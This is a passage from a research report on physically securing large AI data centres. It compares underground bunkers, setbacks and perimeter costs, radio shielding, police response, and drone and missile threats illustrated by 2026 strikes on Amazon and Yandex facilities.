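Hall estimates that a new underground data centre takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. His estimate may be optimistic for a large cavern, since excavation alone took three years for the DUNE neutrino laboratory, according to Sanford Underground Research Facility's *Event marks excavation completion on colossal caverns for underground neutrino laboratory, DUNE*. Lefdal's customers typically move in about 12 months after signing a contract, because the tunnels and shared power and cooling already exist.

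A developer that ordered a new bunker in late 2026 would therefore finish no earlier than the end of 2029, the last year of the SL5 Task Force's target. It would also have to guess the size of future hardware, because widening a tunnel around running servers is difficult. Lefdal expects that within three or four years racks will arrive as single units measuring 3 by 6 metres and weighing 35,000 pounds (16 tonnes), and it is planning wider doors and stronger floors for them.

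### Keeping out water and holding up the rock

Groundwater seeps into almost any deep excavation, and pumps have to lift it out for as long as the site exists. Lifting 50 litres a second by 100 metres takes about 70 kilowatts if the pumps are 70 per cent efficient. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs $37,000 a year. Pumping the same flow from Sanford's main laboratory level, 4,850 feet down, would cost about 15 times as much. Spare pumps and backup power matter more than the electricity bill, because a long pumping failure could flood the site.

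Some of the water also needs treatment. Sanford runs a wastewater plant, and the Pentagon awarded a $671,000 contract in 2024 to maintain and improve the treatment of Cheyenne Mountain's water supply.

Damp air does more damage at an AI site than in most mines because it corrodes electronics and the seams of a radio shield. Cold pipes make this worse because water condenses on them. In air at 20°C and 50 per cent humidity, condensation forms on any surface below about 9°C, and Lefdal's fjord water is 8°C. Operators have to insulate such pipes and run dehumidifiers, which need filters, drains and power.

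Underground facilities have to maintain their rock support, which surface buildings don't need. Excavation changes the stresses in the rock, and loose blocks can fall years later. Cheyenne Mountain has 110,000 steel bolts, each 6 to 36 feet long, holding its walls together. Bolts rust and loosen, so staff have to inspect them. If two people checked a twentieth of the bolts each year, at ten minutes a bolt, the work would take about 1,830 person-hours a year and cost $183,000 at $100 per person-hour. A serious repair would cost much more, since workers might have to move servers before drilling into the roof.

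The need to support the roof also limits the layout. A roof 200 metres wide would need pillars, so the example hall could not keep its shape underground. If the caverns were 20 metres wide, about the width proposed at Sanford, the hall would be split into ten, each 200 metres long. With 20 metres of rock between them, the site would be 380 metres across, and the network cables between chips would have to be longer.

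### Air, fire and access

At 10 litres a second each, 100 people in the hall need only one cubic metre of fresh air a second. But the ventilation must also handle smoke, generator fumes and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from granite and many other rocks and raises the risk of lung cancer. Steady airflow dilutes radon cheaply, so the fans have to run even when the hall is nearly empty. A developer that narrows the air intakes to keep out attackers may have to install stronger fans.

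Ventilation can be extremely expensive where the air is dangerous. ExchangeMonitor's *New WIPP ventilation system, utility shaft ended up costing about $770M* (2026) reports that a new ventilation system at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground nuclear-waste store in New Mexico, cost $485 million. A utility shaft brought the total to about $770 million. An AI site should pay far less, because the plant's system has to contain radioactive contamination and officials blamed part of the cost on the pandemic and a change of subcontractor.

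Fire safety conflicts with security. Capacity describes Lefdal as having one way in and one way out, which makes it easier to guard but dangerous if smoke fills the tunnel. Walking 700 metres takes about ten minutes at a normal pace, but 23 minutes at half a metre a second in thick smoke, which is longer than many breathing sets last. A safe site needs a second exit or a sealed refuge with its own air, and a second exit into a Red Zone needs another vestibule and set of alarms.

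Lefdal requires everyone underground to wear a tracking device, which helps rescuers find them. A radio tracker would violate the SL5 draft's ban on wireless devices, so staff in a Red Zone would need a wired alternative, such as badge readers at each door.

Access also affects guards and repairs. Guards at a slow run would need almost six minutes to cover 700 metres, so a team based at the tunnel entrance could not meet a five-minute alarm limit on foot. The developer would have to station guards inside the mountain or give them a vehicle. Trucks can deliver whole racks through a road tunnel. At Sanford, people and materials travel through two main shafts, so a 16-tonne rack would need a hoist strong and wide enough to carry it, and a broken hoist could halt both deliveries and repairs.

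### Removing 100 megawatts of heat

If air had to carry away the example hall's heat, the flow needed would be

airflow = heat / (air density × specific heat × temperature rise)

Removing 100 MW of heat with air that warms by 15°C takes 100,000,000 / (1.2 × 1,005 × 15), or about 5,500 cubic metres of air a second. Even at 10 metres a second, the speed of a strong wind, this would require intake tunnels with a total cross-section of 550 square metres, roughly that of ten two-lane road tunnels, and the same again for exhaust. The shielded hall's pipes remove the same heat with only 2.4 cubic metres of water a second, so an underground hall needs water pipes too.

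The pipes must end somewhere that can absorb the heat, which at Lefdal is the fjord. There, twelve 7.5 MW heat exchangers transfer heat from a closed freshwater loop to cold seawater, giving 90 MW of cooling on the main level. The example hall would need at least 14 exchangers of this size for its chips alone, plus spares. ABB, a supplier to Lefdal, says that because the site is below sea level, it doesn't need expensive pumps to lift the seawater. In a pipe with both ends in the fjord, the weight of the water coming down balances that of the water going up, so the pumps mainly overcome friction.

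An inland bunker would probably use dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans. ASHRAE, the engineering society for heating and cooling, notes that modern liquid-cooled servers can be cooled with warm water, so dry coolers can release their heat without chillers. But the dry coolers need the same 5,500 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 15°C, so they have to stand outside. This makes them the most exposed part of the bunker, and a small drone could damage them.

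### Whether underground sites are cheaper to cool

TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* lists a naturally cool environment among the advantages of building below ground. The rock does start cool, but it conducts heat slowly, and the layer next to the cavern soon warms up. For a large, flat surface that stays at a constant temperature, the heat flow into each square metre is

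heat flow = k × ΔT / √(π × α × t)

where k is how well the rock conducts heat, ΔT is how much warmer the surface is than the distant rock, α is how fast temperature changes spread through the rock, and t is the time since heating began. For typical granite, k is about 3 watts per metre per degree and α about 1.3 millionths of a square metre a second. With a difference of 20°C, the rock takes in 18 watts per square metre after a month and 5 watts after a year.

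If the ten caverns are 10 metres high, they have 124,000 square metres of rock surface. Of the 100 MW of heat, the rock absorbs about 2.3 MW after a month and less than 0.7 MW after a year. The surrounding rock could therefore help cool an archive of old files or a lightly used server room, but it makes almost no difference to an AI hall.

Cooling with cold seawater does lower electricity costs. Engineers measure a data centre's overhead by dividing its total power by the power that reaches the computers, a ratio called power usage effectiveness. The example hall's ratio is about 1.27, and DCD reports a guaranteed 1.15 at Lefdal. Reaching 1.15 would save the hall 12 MW, or roughly $5.6 million of its $59 million electricity bill. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the extra yearly cost of a new bunker. The saving could be a real advantage for a mine that costs no more to fit out than an ordinary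 building, but a surface data centre beside the same fjord could get most of it too.

The other reason for Lefdal's low costs is cheap hydropower, which also doesn't depend on building inside rock. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) gives electricity costs of 4 to 5 cents a unit for an AI data centre under construction in northern Norway, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe.

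ABB quotes Lefdal's efficiency for 5 kW racks, whereas the racks in the example hall use 100 kW each. DCD reports that the site can now cool racks of up to 300 kW with liquid, so high density alone is not an obstacle. But Gnibga and Chien point out that cooling and power equipment does not shrink as racks become more powerful. They expect racks to grow from more than 120 kW today to perhaps 1 MW in 2029. The servers for a given amount of computing will then need less space underground, and cooling and power equipment will take up a growing share of the total.

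| Cost | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Excavation, rock support, waterproofing, dehumidifying | Floor area and rock surface |
| Power cables, transformers, pumps, pipes, heat exchangers | Heat output |
| Groundwater pumping | Inflow and depth |
| Fresh air, refuges, escape routes | Number of people and length of tunnel |
| Lifts and access tunnels | Depth and the size of the largest rack |

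Doubling the power of each rack could nearly halve the excavation for the racks, but the pipes would still have to carry 100 MW of heat.

### What existing sites spend

The clearest official figure is from the Sanford Underground Research Facility, whose *SURF Overview* (2025) puts federal operations funding at $35 million a year and staff at 220, including part-timers. In 2019, SDPB's *Sanford Lab Signs Cooperative Agreement With DOE* put running costs at just over $20 million, up about $7 million in nearly three years. The laboratory's director said at the time that it had been operating on a shoestring budget, so some of the growth may have gone to maintenance it had put off.

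The $35 million also supports science and education, and the site is unusually large and deep. It has about 600 kilometres of tunnels, of which the laboratory maintains about 35 kilometres for research (Sanford Underground Research Facility, *SURF Science Overview*, 2025). But its electrical capacity is only 24 MW (Sanford Underground Research Facility, *SURF Electrical Infrastructure*, 2025), less than a quarter of what the example hall needs for computing alone. If the hall's underground upkeep cost as much as all of Sanford's operations, it would add about 4 per cent to the hall's yearly cost.

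Cheyenne Mountain's running costs are much less clear. The Denver Post reviewed contract notices and found spending of at least tens of millions of dollars a year, some of it on missile-warning and communications equipment that any command centre would need. When the military planned to move most of the mountain's work to an ordinary base, its commander predicted savings of $150 million to $200 million a year. GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2007) found no documents to support that figure. Officials had identified at least $41.7 million in one-off costs for the move and $5.5 million a year in new costs. The plan also kept all 263 of the mountain's Air Force support staff in place. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost about $26 million a year, regardless of how many other people worked there.

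Civil-defence shelters are a poor guide to the cost of underground AI facilities because shelter ventilation serves people, who each give off about 100 watts of heat. One 100 kW rack produces as much heat as 1,000 people, and the example hall produces as much as a million people.

Lefdal is the closest match to an AI site, but it does not publish its maintenance costs separately. It has about 47 employees, according to 3i Group's filing, or roughly a fifth of Sanford's staff. At the same assumed $100,000 each, they would cost about $4.7 million a year, although this includes sales staff and leaves out contractors. A shallow mine like Lefdal, with a road tunnel and one main working level, probably costs far less to maintain than an old gold mine like Sanford, with shafts more than a kilometre deep.

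## Keeping people and vehicles at a distance

A developer can surround its hall with empty ground instead of putting it under rock. Distance weakens blasts and stray radio signals, and open ground gives guards a clear view of anyone approaching. The developer must buy more land and build a longer fence, and may also pay more for staff and power if the only available space is far from a city.

### Exclusion areas, protected areas and other zones

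The term "exclusion zone" has several meanings. The strictest legal one applies to nuclear reactors and does not concern attackers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2013) defines a reactor's exclusion area as the surrounding land where the plant's operator has authority over all activities and can remove people and property. A public road, railway or river may cross it if the operator can arrange to control traffic in an emergency, but normally nobody may live there.

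The exclusion area around a nuclear plant protects the public from radiation. For older sites and test reactors, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* sets its size by radiation dose. A person on the boundary for the first two hours after an assumed release must receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, about 80 times what an American gets from natural sources in a year. An AI hall releases nothing comparable, so these distances don't indicate how much land it needs. The distances may also change, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed new siting rules in July 2026 and hoped to review a final version around the end of the year, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

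Much of the land around a nuclear plant is open to visitors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Reactor Access Zones* mentions visitor centres and boat ramps that anyone can use. Guards concentrate on a much smaller protected area, generally inside two parallel fences. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, the operator must search people and vehicles before they enter the protected area and put vital equipment behind at least two barriers.

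The isolation zone is a strip next to the protected area's outer barrier. The operator keeps it clear so that sensors and cameras can detect intruders before they get through the barrier. The rule for reactors gives no width and requires only enough room to observe both sides of the barrier. A separate rule for stored spent fuel, reproduced by FindLaw, gives a typical width of 20 feet (6 metres) on each side.

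Stand-off distance is the gap between a building and the nearest point an attacker could reach, usually in a vehicle. A nuclear plant must place vehicle barriers far enough away to protect its safety equipment from a bomb, and the operator calculates the distance for each site. No comparable federal rule appears to cover private data centres.

SCIFs have a zone to guard against eavesdropping, which US agencies call inspectable space. NIST's glossary entry *inspectable space* defines it as the space around equipment where TEMPEST eavesdropping is impractical or where someone has legal authority to find and remove a listening device. The organisation doesn't have to own all of this space. According to the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), it can include car parks that the organisation inspects at random every day, public roads with a parking ban,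 and thick woodland with little vehicle access. The space also extends vertically, so for an office in a tower, the floors above and below matter as much as the street.

| Zone | Purpose | Legal basis | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor exclusion area | Limit the public's radiation dose after an accident | 10 CFR 100 | Plant operator |
| Protected area and isolation zone | Detect saboteurs and keep them out | 10 CFR 73.55 | Plant operator |
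| Stand-off distance | Weaken the effect of a vehicle bomb | 10 CFR 73.55 for reactors, mostly the owner's choice elsewhere | Landowner or road authority |
| Inspectable space | Deny eavesdroppers a place to listen | TEMPEST rules for SCIFs | Building's occupant, neighbours and public authorities |

A private AI developer in the United States can fence land that it owns or leases and remove trespassers, but it needs the local authority's consent or an easement to close a public road or stop a neighbour from building. An easement is a legal right to restrict how a neighbour uses land. One that bans buildings and parked vehicles would still let a farmer grow crops, so it should cost less than buying the field. The federal government controls the airspace.

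In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest fences and controlled areas as possible outer layers of an SL5 site. They ask developers to consider these layers when choosing a location but set no minimum distance.

### Blast and distance

FEMA's *Design Guidance*, from the US emergency-management agency, describes extra distance as one of the most effective protections against a bomb, because air pressure falls rapidly away from the explosion. *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*, a US military handbook, compares explosions of different sizes using a scaled distance:

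scaled distance = R / W^(1/3)

R is the distance from the explosion and W is the weight of the charge. Two explosions at the same scaled distance produce about the same peak pressure. If the designer doubles R, an attacker needs a charge eight times as heavy to produce the same pressure, because the cube root of eight is two. A charge twice as heavy requires only 26 per cent more distance to keep the pressure the same.

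The rule works best on open ground. The National Research Council's *Blast Effects on Buildings and People* (2003) warns that shock waves reflect off neighbouring structures, especially in dense cities, where a street can act like a canyon. A city building may therefore need more distance than one on open ground, but it probably has less space available.

Distance gives no protection if a truck can drive across it. The rules for nuclear plants require fixed and movable vehicle barriers, backup power or a manual control for the movable ones, and regular checks for tampering. Where a railway enters the protected area, the operator must install a derailer, remove a section of track or restrict access to the sidings. AI sites have a similar weak point because trucks delivering racks and transformers have to reach the building. Guards need a yard at the outer barrier where they can search each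 truck before it approaches the building.

The most exposed essential equipment may be the transformers, generators and cooling units outside, as with a bunker, so the designer should measure the distance from them as well as from the hall.

### Signals and distance

In open space, the strength of a radio field is inversely proportional to distance, so it falls by 6 dB with each doubling of distance and by 20 dB with each tenfold increase. Moving a listener from 10 metres away to one kilometre weakens the field they receive by 40 dB, about the reduction contractors aim for with a layer of foil. A 100 dB reduction from the level at 10 metres would require a distance of 1,000 kilometres.

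A one-kilometre setback around the example hall would take 480 hectares, or about 1,190 acres. The land would cost $24 million at an assumed $20,000 an acre, and nearly $300 million at $250,000 an acre. Distance alone is therefore a poor substitute for strong shielding, though land that the developer already needs for other reasons can provide 20 dB of attenuation at no extra cost.

Distance is more useful at low frequencies, where steel shielding is least effective. Near a small source, a magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, or 60 dB for each tenfold increase, and at 1 kHz this holds for tens of kilometres. The commercial steel enclosure described earlier provides only 20 dB against magnetic fields at that frequency. The real benefit of distance would be smaller than 60 dB, because a hall 200 metres wide is not a small source to a listener 100 metres away.

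Distance gives little protection against signals that travel along metal wires and pipes, so even a site in the middle of a desert would need filters on its power lines.

US rules for SCIFs make some allowance for controlled ground. According to the Department of Defense, SCIFs on military bases in the United States normally need no TEMPEST measures beyond separating equipment and wiring for classified data from the rest. A SCIF may need more if it is off base, is close to a foreign organisation or shares a wall with a non-government tenant. ODNI's *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist* asks how far away the site boundary is in each direction, and whether foreign nationals occupy or foreign organisations control any area within 100 metres. The questions are the same for military bases and for company campuses with round-the-clock guards. A campus can therefore present the same kind of evidence as a base,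 but a TEMPEST specialist still has to decide how much weight to give it.

Outer layers of security can also save money on walls. In the United States, a SCIF where secret material lies in the open needs walls reinforced with metal mesh or plywood, but standard walls are enough if it has layered security around it. If the example office were on one floor with walls 12 feet high, it would have about 15,000 square feet of outer wall. At an assumed $20 a square foot for the reinforcement, the saving would be only $300,000.

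The SL5 draft requires shielding in every Red Zone, so a developer following it could not use distance as a substitute. This may be too strict for a hall in the middle of a large guarded campus, particularly against high-frequency signals that need a nearby receiver. But distance from the boundary would not stop an SL5 attacker from using a receiver planted inside the fence.

### How much land a setback takes

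If a square building has sides of length L and needs a clear distance s on every side, the whole plot is a square with sides of L + 2s. Subtracting the building leaves

extra land = (L + 2s)² − L² = 4Ls + 4s²

For the example hall, L is 200 metres. A 100-metre setback takes 80,000 + 40,000 = 120,000 square metres, or 12 hectares. A 200-metre setback takes 160,000 + 160,000 = 320,000 square metres, or 32 hectares. The second 100 metres therefore adds 20 hectares, compared with 12 for the first. If a yard for cooling and power equipment extends 50 metres from each wall and needs the same protection, L becomes 300 metres and a 100-metre setback takes 16 hectares.

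Halls that share a setback need much less land for it. Four halls built close together in a two-by-two block with 400-metre sides need 20 hectares for a 100-metre setback. That is five hectares per hall, compared with 12 for a hall on its own. A large campus can therefore afford a setback more easily than a single building can, although an attack on the campus could affect all four halls at once.

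Some developers may already own enough land for a 100-metre setback. Security Today's *Modern AI Campuses Need Layered Perimeter Security Systems* (2026) reports that data-centre sites are growing past 50 acres. A square plot of that size has sides of 450 metres, so the example hall could stand in the middle with 125 metres on each side. The setback would then add little cost beyond stronger barriers and a layout that keeps car parks and public roads away from the building.

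### What the land and perimeter cost

Land prices vary so much that a single average would be misleading, so the estimates here are based on assumed prices of $20,000 an acre in a remote area, $250,000 at a mid-priced data-centre site and $3 million in a crowded market. The yearly cost of land is the 10 per cent return on the money tied up in it.

The perimeter is 4L + 8s, which is 1,600 metres for a 100-metre setback and 2,400 metres for a 200-metre one. The unit costs in the next table are also assumptions, and a contractor's quote could easily be double or half those figures.

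| Perimeter item | Assumed price | 100 m setback | 200 m setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parallel fences | $400 a metre | $0.64 million | $0.96 million |
| Barrier that stops vehicles | $1,500 a metre | $2.40 million | $3.60 million |
| Patrol road | $600 a metre | $0.96 million | $1.44 million |
| Cameras, lights and sensors | $500 a metre | $0.80 million | $1.20 million |
| Two vehicle gates | $500,000 each | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
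| Total | | $5.8 million | $8.2 million |

A perimeter at 100 metres costs about $1.2 million a year, and one at 200 metres costs about $1.6 million. In these estimates, the cameras and sensors are annualised over five years and the other items at 13 per cent, and 5 per cent of the total is then added for upkeep.

| Land price per acre | 100 m setback: land and perimeter, per year | 200 m setback: land and perimeter, per year |
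|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| $250,000 | $1.9 million | $3.6 million |
| $3 million | $10 million | $25 million |

At the middle price, a 200-metre setback costs about 0.4 per cent of the hall's $850 million a year. Even in the crowded market it costs 3 per cent, less than half the lower estimate for a new bunker. These figures overstate the security premium, because an ordinary data centre would already have some land, a fence and cameras.

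Stronger walls can replace part of the distance. The hall's outer walls cover 8,000 square metres if they are 10 metres high. If strengthening them to withstand a charge eight times as heavy costs an extra $1,000 a square metre, the total is $8 million, or $1.04 million a year at 13 per cent. Extending the setback from 100 to 200 metres offsets the same increase in blast pressure, and needs another 49 acres and $490,000 a year for the longer perimeter. On these assumptions, extending the setback is cheaper than strengthening the walls if land costs less than about $110,000 an acre. The developer can also sell the extra land later, which it cannot do with the stronger walls.

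Empty ground does little to slow an intruder. Someone running at 5 metres a second crosses 100 metres in 20 seconds and 200 metres in 40, while guards may have five minutes to respond, so most of the delay has to come from fences, doors and locks. The ground mainly helps guards see what set off an alarm, and only if they can see all of it. Security Today notes that large AI campuses often border poorly lit service roads, substations and utility yards, and describes operators combining radar with thermal and ordinary cameras. If a deer sets off a sensor, a second camera can let a guard identify it without driving to the far fence.

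### City and remote sites

Offices are harder to move away from cities because researchers want to live in them. If the example office occupied two floors, a 30-metre setback around it would need almost three acres. At $10 million an acre, a plausible price in an expensive city, the land would cost $29 million. Shielding the same office costs $20.2 million in the Army model. Setbacks and shielding protect against different threats, but a developer with a tight budget and no specific fear of truck bombs would probably choose shielding.

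A data hall can go almost anywhere with power and a fibre connection. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue for building large AI data centres in remote places. They expect rival states to threaten sabotage against any country that tries to gain a decisive lead in AI, much as nuclear powers deter each other. If a state did attack a data centre, a remote location would keep the attack away from people in cities, as it would have for the missile silos that governments put far from major cities during the Cold War.

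This is a good reason to build data centres in remote places to protect the public, but it doesn't show that they are safer from attack there. A rival may be more willing to strike a building in a desert than one in a suburb, because the attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also see the threat of sabotage as a useful restraint on a race for dominance, whereas a developer that builds to SL5 is trying to prevent sabotage. A remote site mainly benefits the people who would otherwise live nearby, while the developer bears most of the cost, so a government that wants remote sites may have to require them or help pay for them.

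If a remote hall needs 100 workers on site, and each costs an extra $30,000 a year in pay, travel and housing, staffing adds $3 million a year. If the hall also needs a new 50-kilometre power line at $1.5 million a kilometre, that adds $75 million, or $9.8 million a year. Cheaper land for a 100-metre setback saves $0.7 million a year compared with a mid-priced site, so the remote hall costs about $12 million a year more. Most of this extra cost disappears if the site is beside a power station with spare capacity. A long power line is also a security problem because nobody can guard all 50 kilometres of it.

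### Government land

Government sites may offer space, existing fences and control over nearby roads. In July 2025, the Department of Energy selected four of its sites for AI data centres and energy projects: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. In October 2025, the Air Force invited companies to propose data centres on about 3,100 acres across five bases. That is enough land for about 78 example halls, each with a 100-metre setback, ignoring roads, substations and the shape of the plots.

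The direct saving on security is modest. If a base supplied the land and the whole outer perimeter for free, a developer with a 100-metre setback would save $1.9 million a year compared with a mid-priced site. Any rent would reduce that saving. Existing power connections or quicker permission to build could be worth far more.

Leasing space on a base also makes the developer dependent on the government, which controls the gates and could delay foreign employees, visiting technicians or urgent deliveries. Before signing, the developer should find out whether the base's guards will respond to alarms inside the hall, how quickly, and who pays for them. If they only protect the outer boundary, the hall still needs its own response team.

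### The demands on local police

Outside government land, a serious incident is likely to involve the local police, however good the company's guards are. Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion piece by a writer with decades in policing and national security, argues that operators should talk to the police chief or sheriff while planning a data centre. Even if the company operates in several states, the local force may have only a handful of officers available to respond.

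Police take longer to reach remote sites. An officer 40 kilometres away who drives at 100 kilometres an hour needs 24 minutes to arrive, almost five times the shortest limit for responding to a SCIF alarm. Police can investigate and make arrests, but guards on the site have to handle any attack until they arrive. The same delay affects fire engines and ambulances.

Police1 suggests that operators could help with joint training, exercises, access arrangements and specialised equipment. Mike Chapman, the sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has many data centres, wants common procedures and realistic tests, such as checking whether dispatchers can reach the right person at 2 a.m. and whether responders can get through the gates. Another exercise would cover what to do when the operator wants to restart machines that the police need as evidence.

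Exercises are cheap. If 50 people spend eight hours on one twice a year, at $100 an hour each, the cost is $80,000 a year. Keeping one extra police officer on duty near the site at all times would cost about $490,000 a year, based on the earlier estimate for a guard post at police pay. The article's argument that industry should contribute also serves police budgets, but the request seems reasonable because the officer would add well under 0.1 per cent to the hall's yearly cost. In a remote county, recruiting and training people to fill the post may be harder than paying for it.

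An SL5 site would have to decide in advance how emergency workers get in. Police officers and firefighters would normally need an escort in a Red Zone, and a fire crew cannot wait while someone looks for one. Nuclear plants must design their entry systems to let authorised emergency workers in quickly. An AI developer could also speed up entry by naming escorts on every shift and practising with the local fire service.

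Police also have to deal with people who oppose data centres because of their use of electricity, water or land. Police1 stresses that lawful protest is not a security threat. A setback can leave room for people to protest outside the fence without blocking the road that fire engines need.

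## Drones, missiles and restricted airspace

A drone can fly over a fence and cross a 100-metre setback in seconds. Data-centre operators used to plan mainly for intruders and vehicle bombs, but in 2026 attackers hit large commercial sites in the Gulf and in Russia from the air.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a data centre in Bahrain and damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged structures, cut power and led to water damage from firefighting. At one site the fire department shut off both the mains supply and the generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.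 Backup power is therefore little help during a fire. Iran struck the sites several more times that spring.

Amazon first expected repairs to take several months. More than six months later, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, counted more than 130 computing services still disrupted at the Emirati site and 140 in Bahrain, and only five restored at each. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes Amazon admitting in September that it could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. Amazon keeps each zone, a group of data centres, separate so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. Haranas reports that Amazon also could not restore data in Bahrain, where the strikes damaged several zones.

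The cost of repairing Amazon's data centers does not appear to be public. The $150 million often reported as Amazon's loss is an estimate of the customer charges it waived for March, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers* (2026). Insurance is unlikely to cover the damage because policies normally exclude war.

### The strikes on Yandex

On 8 October 2026, a Ukrainian drone attack started a fire at the Sasovo data centre of Yandex, a Russian technology company, and forced it to close. *Russia's Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (Reuters, in Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the site held tens of thousands of servers and two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its AI model. Over the next few days, drones also hit Yandex sites in Kaluga and Vladimir. The Vladimir site housed the third supercomputer.

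The strike on Yandex's Sasovo data centre was probably aimed at the company, because two other Yandex sites were also hit. On its own, the Sasovo strike could have been explained by the machine-tool plant on the same grounds, which supplies the Russian defence industry. Kyiv also called the strikes on Yandex retaliation, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports that attacks since 23 September had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies.

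Accounts conflict over whether the supercomputers were damaged. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) relays a claim that the cooling system, which used outside air, drew soot into the servers and caused short circuits. Yandex later said that all three machines were undamaged and that it had already moved them to new sites, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы*. Yandex has an interest in reassuring customers, and its claim will be easier to believe once the machines are running again. Even if Yandex is right, soot is a plausible risk, and it is a reason to prefer sealed liquid cooling to outside air.

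Yandex recovered its services faster than Amazon did. Its cloud was still in emergency mode on 12 October, but the key functions of every service were working by 29 October, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). The company had moved important systems to reserve sites prepared in advance, so the three weeks cover the restoration of services, not buildings.

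Yandex was still assessing the damage at the end of October and had given no repair cost. iXBT's *Атаки дронов на дата-центры России усугубили дефицит мощностей* (2026) cites press estimates that the company lost about 115 MW of capacity and that a new 20 MW data centre costs 12 billion roubles without servers. Replacing all 115 MW at that rate would cost 69 billion roubles, or about $860 million at an assumed 80 roubles to the dollar. This figure is probably too high for the buildings, since some equipment may be repairable, but it excludes the servers. By the same estimates, replacing power and cooling equipment would take two to six months, and constructing a new building would take about a year and a half.

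### Who may restrict, detect or stop a drone in the United States

A flight restriction makes it illegal to fly in a given volume of air. Detection alerts guards to a drone, and interception stops it by jamming its signals, catching it or shooting it down. US law treats these three measures very differently, and a developer that gets a flight restriction gains no power to enforce it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls airspace restrictions. Section 2209 of a 2016 aviation law gave the agency 180 days to create a process for owners of fixed sites to request a restriction. The FAA published its proposal almost ten years later, on 6 May 2026, and took comments until 6 July. A developer would need to confirm that a final rule is in force before relying on this process.

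National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes two types of restriction. A standard restriction would typically reach 400 feet (122 metres) above the ground and stop at the property line, and some approved operators would be exempt. A special restriction would exclude everyone without prior approval from both the FAA and a sponsoring agency such as the Department of Homeland Security. The FAA expects more than 9,000 applications over five years.

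Information technology is among the 16 eligible sectors, but applicants must also show that an attack would have a "debilitating impact" on a region or the country. A cloud provider whose customers include hospitals and banks could show this easily. A developer whose SL5 hall serves only its own researchers may find it harder, so it would probably have to base its case on national security and find a federal sponsor.

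The restriction would discourage hobbyists and give police grounds to act. Police could trace a pilot through Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position, but a spy or saboteur would switch it off. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Regulation to Enable Companies to Request Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026) stresses that a restriction would not authorise the site owner to detect or interfere with drones.

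Detecting drones with cameras or microphones raises few legal problems, while radar needs a radio licence. Using equipment that reads the radio link between a drone and its pilot may break federal wiretapping law, so a developer needs legal advice before buying it.

Stopping a drone is mostly reserved for government. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down is a serious crime, and it separately bans private use of radio jammers. Congress first exempted the departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security for certain sites and missions. In December 2025, it extended the exemption to state and local police who complete federal training. Law360's *How New Counter-Drone Rule Will Reshape Event Security* describes a later interim rule as one of the most structured frameworks yet for stopping unauthorised drones, with consequences for police and for airport and stadium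 operators. Private data-centre owners still have to call someone with the legal power to stop a drone.

That call will usually come too late. A small drone flying at 15 metres a second covers the last 2 kilometres in a little over two minutes, and a fast attack drone flying at 350 kilometres an hour covers them in 21 seconds. Unless a trained police team is already on site, detection mostly helps guards to clear people from exposed areas, search the roof afterwards and look for the pilot. Some government bases and laboratories already have legal authority to stop drones, which may be a stronger reason to lease government land than free fencing. The developer should find out whether that authority would cover its building.

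### How Russia divides the task

Russia's digital ministry responded to the October strikes with recommendations for every data centre in the country, whether planned, under construction or running. CNews' *Власти выдали ЦОДам требования по защите от атак БПЛА* (2026) describes three categories. The top one covers sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more, the next covers regional and industry systems, and the lowest covers corporate data centres whose loss would mainly hurt their owners. The machine halls, cooling and power supply must survive blast and fragments. The defences also include electronic equipment, which a private owner in the United States could not use against a drone.

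The state coordinates this work, but companies pay for much of it. Kommersant's *Дата-центры переводят в защищенный режим* (2026) quotes an executive who questions how many of Russia's roughly 250 data centres the military could protect with air defences or soldiers. Experts expect the work to take six months to a year and to permanently raise data-centre prices by 5 to 10 per cent.

Kommersant's *Предприятия закрываются от дронов* (2025) reports that, by April 2025, suppliers estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Russian civilian industrial companies had some anti-drone equipment, though suppliers have reason to make their products look popular. The article also reports growing complaints from customers that the systems worked poorly.

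### Screens and hardened roofs

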